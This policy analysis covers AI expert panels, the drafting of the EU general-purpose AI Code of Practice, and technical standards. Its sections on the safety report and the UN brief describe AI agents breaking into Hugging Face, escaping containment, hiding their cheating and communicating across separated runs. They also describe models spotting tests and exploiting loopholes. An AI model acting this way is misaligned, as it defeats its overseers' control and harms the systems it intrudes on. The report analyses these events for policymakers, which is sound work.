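A panel that publishes a single agreed text is easier to quote and harder for a lobbyist to discredit. But the text can hide disagreement among the members, which is what a legislator most needs to know about. Suppose 20 members of a panel think the chance of some disaster is 1% and the other 20 think it is 31%. The average is 16%, which nobody on the panel believes, and all 40 could sign a sentence saying the disaster is "possible but uncertain". Members who think 1% might support an insurance requirement, while those who think 31% might want to halt development. A legislator who sees only the agreed sentence can't tell that the panel is split or ask what would settle the disagreement.

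In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described its members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous", and noted that no member had to endorse every point. Not requiring full agreement lets the 40 members publish on time, but readers don't learn who disagreed about what. Signed dissents would show this, though a hostile politician could quote a dissent and ignore the rest of the report. An anonymous table of the members' estimates, with the reasons for high and low answers, would give most of the same information with less public drama.

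Governments may also want a say in the text. At the IPCC, they approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for them to disown the science later but also lets them weaken the text. Oweke recounts that developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the UN panel's work and that richer countries fiercely opposed this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. Governments could then object publicly without changing what the scientists wrote.

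The case against letting a panel recommend policy is that recommendations depend on values as well as facts. Two people can agree that a model slightly raises the risk of a biological attack and still disagree about banning it. If a panel endorses a policy, opponents of that policy have a reason to attack the science. The case for recommendations is that findings often go unused because nobody has worked out what a law based on them would look like. The California group took a reasonable middle position by proposing principles for legislation, such as protecting whistleblowers, without endorsing a bill. It helped that the governor who asked for the advice had the power to sign a bill into law.

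### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues wrote the second edition for policymakers facing what they call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. It leaves out bias, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered, to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

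In the first edition, as Bommasani and colleagues summarise it, the writers separated risks with clear evidence of harm, such as scams and privacy violations, from those where the evidence was unclear but growing, such as AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control. They also reported that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. For the second edition they added forecasts and four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. They don't give a single probability for each danger. In each section they list the gaps in the evidence, and they mark references from AI companies with an asterisk so that readers can see how much a claim relies on a developer's word.

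Legislators can use the scenarios to test each clause they draft. For example, a yearly audit might work well if progress stalls, but if capabilities accelerate, a developer could train and use several new models between audits.

On severe risks, the main findings of the 2026 edition were:

- **Cyberattacks.** Criminals and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The writers could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more.
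- **Biological and chemical weapons.** Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It remained hard to judge how far the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still held people back.
- **Loss of control.** The writers concluded that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but were improving in relevant areas. Models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

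Five months later, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This did not strictly refute the conclusion about loss of control, which was defined as having no clear path to regaining control, because people did stop the agents. The second half of that finding, about loopholes in tests, held up much better, but a legislator who had read only the first half would have been badly prepared for the break-in.

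### The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident

The UN panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, 62 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. That is very fast for an international scientific body, and it meant diplomats had the brief two days before the Security Council briefing. The panel saved time by releasing an "advance unedited version", and Oweke points out that thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

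The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI worked from disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR (an organisation that tests AI models) and wider research. According to the summary on the panel's website, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents escaped, hid their cheating and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. No human directed the individual steps.

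Researchers had long argued that loss of control requires a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel traced the goals to training, where a model can learn to get a high score without doing the task (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). More capable agents would be better at finding loopholes and concealing what they did, so people might not be able to stop later agents even though they had stopped these.

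The last step is sound, since a guard who catches a clumsy burglar has learned little about skilled ones. The claim about training is weaker, because one incident at one company can't show how common such goals are across the industry. The panel answered that other research had found similar behaviour. It also accepted a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and described this as the incident's immediate lesson. Both explanations can be true, and they call for different laws. Better containment addresses the security failure, but may not be enough for an agent that understands its containment and plans around it.

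The panel declined to estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it also declined to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and made no recommendations. The press release used stronger language, describing the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling", so a legislator is better off quoting the brief.

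Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, rejected the whole approach. They argued that the system did what its makers had built it to do. In their view, OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal and weak rules, which led to harmful shortcuts, and the natural remedy was to hold the company liable. They also objected to the panel's language, including its statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward in order to benefit the group.

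The critics have a point about the language. Researchers can observe that an agent hid its cheating, but the word "willingly" goes beyond what they observed, and the panel's disclaimer about such words doesn't fully fix the problem. The critics' argument about liability is weaker. The panel did discuss liability, and noted how hard it would be to prove causation, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one firm. A company that expects to pay for damage has a good reason to be careful, but it still has to answer the technical question of which precautions work.

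### What California took from its working group

In his veto message, quoted in the California State Assembly's analysis, Newsom had objected to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". In response, the working group drew on research on current models and on history. Its examples included tobacco and energy companies that knew more about the harm from their products than they told the public. The group drew its motto, "trust but verify", from these examples.

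The group set out eight principles. The table below breaks the broader ones into specific things a statute can do and compares them with the text of SB 53.

| Recommendation in 2025 | What SB 53 does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target the rules, balancing benefits against risks | Puts most duties on large developers of frontier models | Entered |
| Act on modelling and foresight as well as observed harm | Covers foreseeable catastrophic risks before anyone is hurt | Entered |
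| Assess risks early, while design choices are still open | Makes large developers describe how they assess and reduce risks before release or extensive internal use | Entered |
| Publish safety practices, security practices and tests before release | Requires a safety framework and, for each new model, a transparency report | Entered |
| Publish how developers acquire data and what effects their models have in use | No such duty | Left out |
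| Use the industry's expertise but verify its claims independently | Lets developers write their own frameworks; requires no outside check | Changed |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protects employees whose work concerns critical safety risks; large developers need an anonymous channel | Changed |
| Give outside evaluators a legal safe harbour | No such protection; large developers must say how far they involved outside evaluators | Left out |
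| Collect reports of harm from AI in use | Covers only critical safety incidents; the public may report them too | Changed |
| Fit thresholds to the aim, and be ready to replace them | Uses computation and revenue; a state department recommends updates each year | Changed |

The most important change concerns verification. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed them before passing it. The law still penalises false statements, which deters lying, but a court can punish a false statement only if someone discovers it. The group had proposed outside evaluation largely because companies control the evidence. False statements are also harder to discover without the safe harbour, which would have protected researchers who test a model in good faith from lawsuits by its developer.

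SB 53's transparency rules also leave out the effects of models in use, the area where developers were most secretive. The group relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose. Developers averaged 47% for risks, 31% for measures to reduce them, 32% for the sources of their data and 15% for effects in use. SB 53 does require disclosure about risks, but developers were already most open about those. It also leaves out data sources, which is defensible because California had already passed a separate law on training data in 2024.

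The group deserves credit for a good part of the statute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* describes the bill as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations. The timing also fits, since the bill covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster in the spring of 2025, and its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added the transparency rules in July, weeks after the group's final report. The idea of published frameworks was older, as companies had promised them at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but the group gave it a form that the governor, who had recently vetoed a stronger bill, could sign.

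### Common complaints about panels

People who distrust panels often say that consensus weakens the findings. In the UN panel's preliminary report, consensus seems to have reduced the detail about disagreements more than it weakened the conclusions. Tucker and colleagues said the report smoothed over disagreements that its mandate required it to document, but the report also states plainly that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. The conclusions might have been weaker too if governments had approved the text line by line.

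The complaint that choosing a panel's members decides its conclusions is harder to answer, partly because the three panels overlap so much. Bengio chairs one, co-chairs another and reviewed the draft of the third. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the California panel's lead writers, helped write the 2026 report and had earlier taken their account of current risks from the 2025 edition. Legislators should therefore not treat agreement among the three panels as three independent confirmations.

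The choice of members probably affects which questions a panel asks more than which facts it reports. Nobody in the dispute over the UN brief denies that the agents broke into Hugging Face. The critics would have chosen a different case, or blamed this one on a careless company. A panel can reduce this effect by publishing how it chose its topics and by giving a few places to people who expect to disagree with the chair.

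Reports also age quickly. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, over a year the length grows by a factor of between

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8

so a figure that was right at the cut-off could be several times too low before the next edition. The California group had to revise its text between the draft in March 2025 and the final version in June, because evidence of the risks had grown in the meantime. The IPCC can take six or seven years over a cycle because the climate changes slowly compared with its reports. AI panels have responded with interim papers, such as the one in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, and with the UN's briefs. A yearly report for settled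 questions and a quick brief after an incident is a good combination, provided that the panel goes back and corrects the briefs. Conclusions about mechanisms, such as models recognising tests, also last longer than scores.

Finally, politicians can set up a panel to avoid deciding. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly audits from 2026. Supporters of SB 1047 can reasonably say that California lost a year and got a weaker law. But Newsom had rejected the stronger bill before the panel existed, and without the panel there might have been no law. UN News' *'The science is here'* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told governments not to wait when he launched the UN panel's preliminary report. However, the UN resolution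 doesn't oblige any government to respond to the panel's findings. A legislature can commit itself more firmly if, when it creates a panel, it sets the date of its own vote and decides which rule will apply if the panel is late.

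## Drafting the EU Code of Practice by consultation

An expert panel can tell a legislature that developers should test their models for dangerous abilities, but someone still has to specify which abilities, how thorough the tests must be and who sees the results. In the EU, thirteen independent experts did this for general-purpose models by writing a voluntary code of practice between September 2024 and July 2025, while about 1,000 participants commented on their drafts.

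### The mandate and the timetable

EU negotiators brought general-purpose AI into the Act late and left the duties vague. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that they chose a code because formal standards would have taken too long. Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for organising the drafting. The Office may invite developers to help draw up the code, while civil society groups, academics and other companies may "support the process". Both sides in the later dispute over access could cite that wording in their favour. The code was due by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act came into force.

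At the end of July 2024 the AI Office opened a public consultation and called for participants. The consultation drew almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary online on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Four working groups each took one subject: transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risk, technical ways to reduce it, and companies' internal governance.

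The AI Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, and ruled out people with financial interests, as Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) note in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures, and Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was a vice-chair for transparency.

In each round, the chairs published a full draft, discussed it with the working groups, held separate workshops for developers, met officials from the member states and collected written comments through an online survey. They then rewrote the draft.

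| Text | Published | Written comments | Time until the next text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | July 2024 | 427 | About two months after it closed |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 | 35 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 336 | 82 days, of which 55 came after the deadline for comments |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Probably 480 or more | 121 days, of which 102 came after the deadline for comments |
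| Final text | 10 July 2025 | | |

The figure for the third draft is inferred from the total. In a closing message to participants, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office counted more than 1,600 responses across all rounds. At most 1,117 of those came from the earlier rounds.

The first round was much too short. If each submission took half an hour to read, one person would need 177 hours to read all 354, which is more than four full working weeks. The chairs had five weeks between drafts, and participants needed part of that time to write their comments. If the chairs divided the reading, none of them would have read everything. In the second draft, they told participants that they had mostly clarified and added detail, and that where a passage had not changed, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet".

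Later rounds were longer, mainly because the chairs missed their deadlines. They had planned the third draft for the week of 17 February and the final text for the spring. The politics also changed during the drafting. According to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), the code had to clarify a law from an earlier period of EU policy after the Commission had made cutting red tape a priority. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

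The final text came out about three weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission and the AI Board approved it in the last days before that date.

### The list of systemic risks

The most contested part of the safety chapter was the list of risks that every developer of a model with systemic risk must assess. The second draft listed five: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight, and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". A weaker category of "additional risks for consideration" included threats to privacy, major accidents and child sexual abuse material.

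Google and Microsoft asked member states, in identical wording, for discrimination to be moved to the weaker category, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The chairs moved it in the third draft. Developers would then have to check for discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee the risk and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

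Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports. In the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), civil society participants objected to leaving such risks to the companies that build products on the models, arguing that the Act makes model developers responsible for every systemic risk, whatever duties other companies have.

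*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the final text, has four compulsory risks, and discrimination is not one of them. But it also requires developers to compile a list of other risks that could be systemic, and names discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material among the examples to draw on. The developer then decides which of these risks qualify as systemic. The non-profit Partnership on AI, which took part in all four working groups, welcomed this approach as broader than the one in earlier drafts.

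The lobbying papers show what change two companies wanted, and the chairs made it in their next draft. This is decent evidence of influence, though the chairs also had a legal reason for the change. The Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities, and less capable models can discriminate just as easily. But the Act also considers a model's reach, and a widely used model can spread bias further, so a reasonable lawyer could have drafted the clause either way.

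### External evaluation

The second draft of the Code required developers to involve external assessors before release only if they couldn't show that the model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market, or if they lacked the expertise to assess a risk themselves.

The chairs explained the competing requests in a box beneath the clause. Developers had said that qualified assessors were still scarce, that assessments might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure could become "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants wanted mandatory outside testing before every release. The chairs tried to satisfy both groups by listing the cases where a developer needs an assessor and by letting the developer disagree with the assessor's conclusions.

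The final text made external evaluation the rule, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code. The new model must not score noticeably higher than the old one on the relevant benchmarks, so this exception is of little use to a company releasing its most capable model yet. A developer can also skip external evaluation if it searches early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

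However, the role of outside assessors shrank from carrying out parts of the whole risk assessment in the second draft to testing the model in the final text. A company's lack of in-house expertise also no longer triggers an outside assessment.

After release, developers must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing users' data, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. The second draft had suggested a 60-day wait. Few participants had objected to this part of the first draft, which may be why so much of it was kept. California's legislators left a comparable protection out of SB 53. The European version is still only a promise by companies that sign, and each company sets the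 criteria for choosing its evaluators. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* asked for more robust protection in future versions.

### What developers must publish

The commitments on public transparency changed the most. The second draft committed developers, "at a minimum", to publish their safety frameworks and their model reports or similar documents. A model report sets out how a developer tested a model and why it considers the risk acceptable. This commitment was already a compromise. Developers had complained that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act, so the chairs let them black out sensitive commercial information and publish a model card, a shorter description that many companies release anyway.

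The final text requires developers to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Developers make the first judgement about whether publication is necessary. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that a cross-party group of European lawmakers complained about the "last-minute removal" of public transparency. Developers are on record as asking for less publication in the first round of consultation. The final text has no boxes explaining its changes, so a reader can't tell from it who asked for the last and largest cut to publication.

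For the biggest companies this may make little practical difference, because Europeans can read the documents these companies already have to publish in California. The AI Office also gets the full European documents, generally without redactions, but much then depends on its ability to read them critically. In a statement on publication day, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs asked the Commission to enlarge the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

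### What the final safety chapter requires

The chapter has ten commitments, down from 19 in the second draft and 16 in the third. They cover the framework, identifying and analysing risks, deciding whether they are acceptable, safeguards, protection against theft, model reports, responsibilities within the company, incidents and record-keeping.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model on 1 October. It must have approved its framework by 17 September, two weeks before release. If it has no external evaluators yet, it might follow the code's example periods and run a public call for 20 business days, then give the evaluators another 20 to do the tests. That takes eight weeks, so the developer should start by early August. The model report is due on the day of release. The AI Office can allow the report to be up to 15 business days late if the developer is acting in good faith and submits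 an interim report with its reasons for going ahead.

The decision to release depends on risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability that the developer defines in advance. The tiers must be measurable, and each of the four compulsory risks must have at least one tier above the model's current capabilities. A developer that finds the risk unacceptable promises not to proceed until it has reduced that risk. Developers must also leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities and users can get around safeguards.

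As under the state laws, developers choose their own limits. In the second draft, the chairs wanted tiers to be, if possible, on "a fixed and comparable scale" across companies, but the final text omits this aim. One company could therefore stop at a level of biological capability that another treats as acceptable, and both could be following the code. The AI Office can at least compare their written justifications.

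Developers must protect unreleased models against insiders and against outside attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million to spend. This doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download.

The code fills in details that the Act leaves open, such as deadlines for reporting incidents. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In the code, Samwald and colleagues set deadlines for an initial report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI, which signed the code, says it concluded on 20 July 2026 that it was probably behind the Hugging Face break-in. If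 the code covered the models involved, which is uncertain for a prototype, OpenAI's initial report was due by 25 July.

### Who signed and what they gain

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta, which had earlier called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper, refused to sign. None of the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, is on the list.

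The number of signatories overstates the reach of the safety chapter, because the chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and many of the 21 signatories are small firms that have no such model. The chairs drafted it on the assumption that it would cover five to 15 companies. Still, nearly all the leading Western developers signed at least this chapter. Trade groups remained unhappy. The technology lobby CCIA said the final code still imposed "a disproportionate burden", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025).

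A company that signs can point to the code when the AI Office asks how it complies. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance another way. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on how to apply the code consistently. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

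A company that signs the code can still be found in breach of its legal duties. Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the code gives no presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised standard, which is intended to replace the code, would give that presumption. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate.

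### The dispute over access

Civil society groups complained that developers had privileged access to the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, drawing on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers, reported that developers attended their own workshops with the chairs. Nearly half of the companies invited, 15 in all, were American. About 350 other organisations were excluded from these workshops. In the general meetings, they had to submit questions beforehand through an app called Slido, where participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten with the most votes. Participants could send emojis but could not unmute themselves or write in a chat.

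The investigation also found smaller obstacles. Participants had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. A writers' organisation asked for a list of participants, did not get one, and noted names from the screen to find allies. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to a participant from the rights organisation Article 19, they learned then that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of again giving a few leading US companies privileged access in the closing stage.

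Industry had the opposite complaint. Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, argued in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that developers made up only about 4% of participants although the code was written for them. They thought the Act entitled developers to a larger role than everyone else, that developers knew best what was technically realistic, and that too many of the chairs came from academia. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers.

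Kroet reported that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied to the civil society groups that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunities "through the same channels". His claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own notices, which describe dedicated workshops for developers. When the chairs published the third draft, they responded more practically by planning extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

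The 4% figure is weak evidence that developers lacked influence. It seems to be their share of the roughly 1,000 registered stakeholders. They made up about 8% of the organisations, a little over 30 of nearly 400. More importantly, a headcount is a poor measure of influence when one group can talk to the chairs directly and another can send emojis. Developers could also refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist threatened to do so, and a civil society representative told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures. That advantage came from making the code voluntary, so no arrangement of the consultation could have removed it.

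Industry has a point about the Act, which allows developers to help draw up the code and others to support the process. Meeting developers separately also makes practical sense, because they know what a test costs, how long it takes and which information would help an attacker, and they may discuss this more freely without competitors' customers and campaigners in the room. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Office to include civil society.

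Keeping the minutes from everyone else is much harder to defend. In December 2024 the European Commission promised, in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), to share the workshop minutes with all participants. Insiders told the investigators that this did not happen. If they are right, other participants could not correct developers' claims about costs or feasibility, because they never learned of them.

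Both camps also distrusted the consultants that the AI Office had hired to support the drafting, namely the firms Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that two campaign groups had prepared a complaint about these ties for the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Insiders said that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Padova and Thess had warned months earlier against giving consultants this task.

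### What an organiser should copy or change

The best feature of the process was the boxes in the second draft, where the chairs explained what had changed, who had wanted the change, and why they agreed or disagreed. Participants who lost an argument could at least see that the chairs had considered it. Organisers should include such boxes in every version, especially the last, because participants have no later chance to ask for an explanation.

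The use of independent chairs is also worth copying. The chairs drafted the code, rather than the companies or their critics. A text written by either side would probably have lost the other's support entirely. Publishing complete drafts, rather than a list of questions, let participants object to particular words.

The developers' workshops should continue, but everyone should receive the minutes before the deadline for written comments. Other groups need their own workshops in the first round, while the Code's structure can still change. A public list of participating organisations takes almost no effort to publish and helps small groups share the work.

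The survey should ask for one comment per clause, with proposed wording and a reason, so that each working group can quickly find the comments that concern it. Someone without clients in the industry should write the summaries, and participants should be able to check how their comments appear in them. The timetable should set aside weeks for reading after each deadline. When the chairs change an important clause at the end, as they did with public transparency, they should reopen only that clause for comment, for about ten days.

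A lawyer should also compare the draft with the statute before the final vote. According to Bertuzzi (2025), Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman in October 2025 that the code excuses developers from supplying some energy data that the Act requires. The Commission had told him that it could only accept or reject the code as a whole. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 and asked the Commission to explain this position, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If the Commission is right, one faulty clause can force it to either approve a mistake or discard nine months of work. An organiser can avoid this by letting the approving body send back a single clause.

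The code also has no firm revision date. The chairs recommended a review about every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027, and emergency updates in rare cases. They were already worried about the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, because the chapter was meant for a handful of companies and estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission's page on the code still has the July 2025 text and announces no revision, although the agents' break-ins of 2026 would give the drafters much to reconsider.

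## Writing technical standards and choosing who writes them

The EU intends to eventually replace its code of practice with a harmonised standard, and the three state laws require large developers to build standards into their frameworks. But hardly any formal standards for severe risks exist. Standards committees and government institutes have slowly begun to write some, and in 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic started planning their own standards body.

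### How a standard gains force

A technical standard is not binding until a government or a customer attaches a consequence to violating it. Suppose a committee publishes a standard for biological-weapons tests that requires giving a model at least ten attempts at each problem. The standard alone does not make it illegal for a developer to allow only one attempt.

In the EU, a company that follows an officially listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity": regulators presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. The European Commission explains that it asks the European standards bodies for a standard, checks that the finished text reflects the law and, if it does, lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company may use its own method instead, but must then prove that the method is adequate. Most companies follow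 the standard because it is cheaper, so a voluntary document can set normal practice for a whole market.

The link is much weaker in US state laws on frontier models, which require only an explanation and don't list the standards that count. A developer could probably comply by citing the ten-attempt standard and explaining why it chose three. Texas's 2025 AI law offers companies more, letting them defend themselves in court by showing that they substantially complied with a particular document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses CAISI.

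A legislator who refers to a standard also has to choose between a dated edition and whichever edition is newest. A dated edition becomes obsolete, but referring to the newest one lets a private committee change the law without a legislative vote, which some American courts treat as an unconstitutional delegation of power. One workable compromise is to name a dated edition and let an agency adopt later ones after a short consultation.

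Governments can also use procurement, by buying only from suppliers that follow a standard. This often needs no new statute, but it reaches only companies that want the government's business. Similarly, a bank can require its AI supplier by contract to follow a standard, and an insurer can make compliance a condition of cover. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026) points out that insurers often join standards organisations and sometimes refuse to insure products that fall short of an approved standard.

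People also need to be able to read standards that affect their legal position, but standards bodies often charge hundreds of dollars for a copy. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled in a toy safety case that an overriding public interest justified free access to harmonised standards.

### The stages and the years they take

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually takes about three years over a standard. The work goes through these stages:

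1. **Proposal.** National standards bodies vote on whether to start the project and offer experts.
2. **Working draft.** A small group of experts writes the text.
3. **Committee draft.** The national bodies on the committee comment, sometimes over several rounds.
4. **Enquiry.** National bodies have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
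5. **Formal vote.** They have another eight weeks to accept or reject the final text.
6. **Publication.** ISO issues the standard and later reviews it.

The European bodies CEN and CENELEC follow a similar process, and the Commission must then check any harmonised standard. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) puts the average time to set a European standard at six years, which the Commission wants to cut to four.

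The AI Act has been a hard test of this system. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver a set of AI standards by April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286, a quality management standard, to 12 July 2026. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, about 41 months after the request.

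Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, a group of organisations concerned with AI quality, blames the delay on the complexity of the standards, the shortage of resources and the need for consensus in one of the largest European standards committees in memory. Parts of the Act also had no counterpart in existing international work, so the experts couldn't simply adapt another standard. Elsewhere Smith describes heated arguments among the hundreds of experts over working methods and the rules on who could take part.

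To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that they could publish certain drafts without a formal vote if national members approve them at the enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. The committee will deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. This is a drawback, because if an expert spots a mistake at that stage, companies may still follow the faulty text until the revision comes out.

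Even so, the EU had to postpone the main duties for many high-risk AI systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for another group to August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) accordingly gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. When a legislature makes its rules depend on unwritten standards, it gives the committee writing them, and anyone able to slow that committee down, some control over the timetable.

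Frontier models change much faster than this. If the length of the software tasks they can complete kept doubling every four to seven months, the pace that the UN panel cited, it would grow over 41 months by a factor of between

2^(41/7) ≈ 58 and 2^(41/4) ≈ 1,200

A quality-management standard can stay useful despite such growth, because companies will still need to keep test records and put someone in charge of them, but a list of test problems will probably become outdated. A committee should therefore standardise things that change slowly, such as what a laboratory must report alongside a score, and put test problems and danger thresholds in an annex that a smaller group can revise every few months.

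The Commission's October 2026 proposal would help a little. It would set clearer deadlines, let companies use interim texts to support their claims of compliance, and allow wider use of specifications from other organisations. It would also clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications" in place of a full standard that isn't ready.

### What the formal committees have for severe risks

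The Commission's request to JTC 21 concerns high-risk AI systems, according to a presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Examples include software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The usual approach to product safety suits these systems fairly well, because the seller knows what the product is for and can check it against that purpose before selling it. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its most dangerous ability may be one that nobody planned. Following EN 18286 would make a developer more orderly, but it would not create a presumption that the developer has met the duties on systemic risk. The code remains the main route for meeting those duties.

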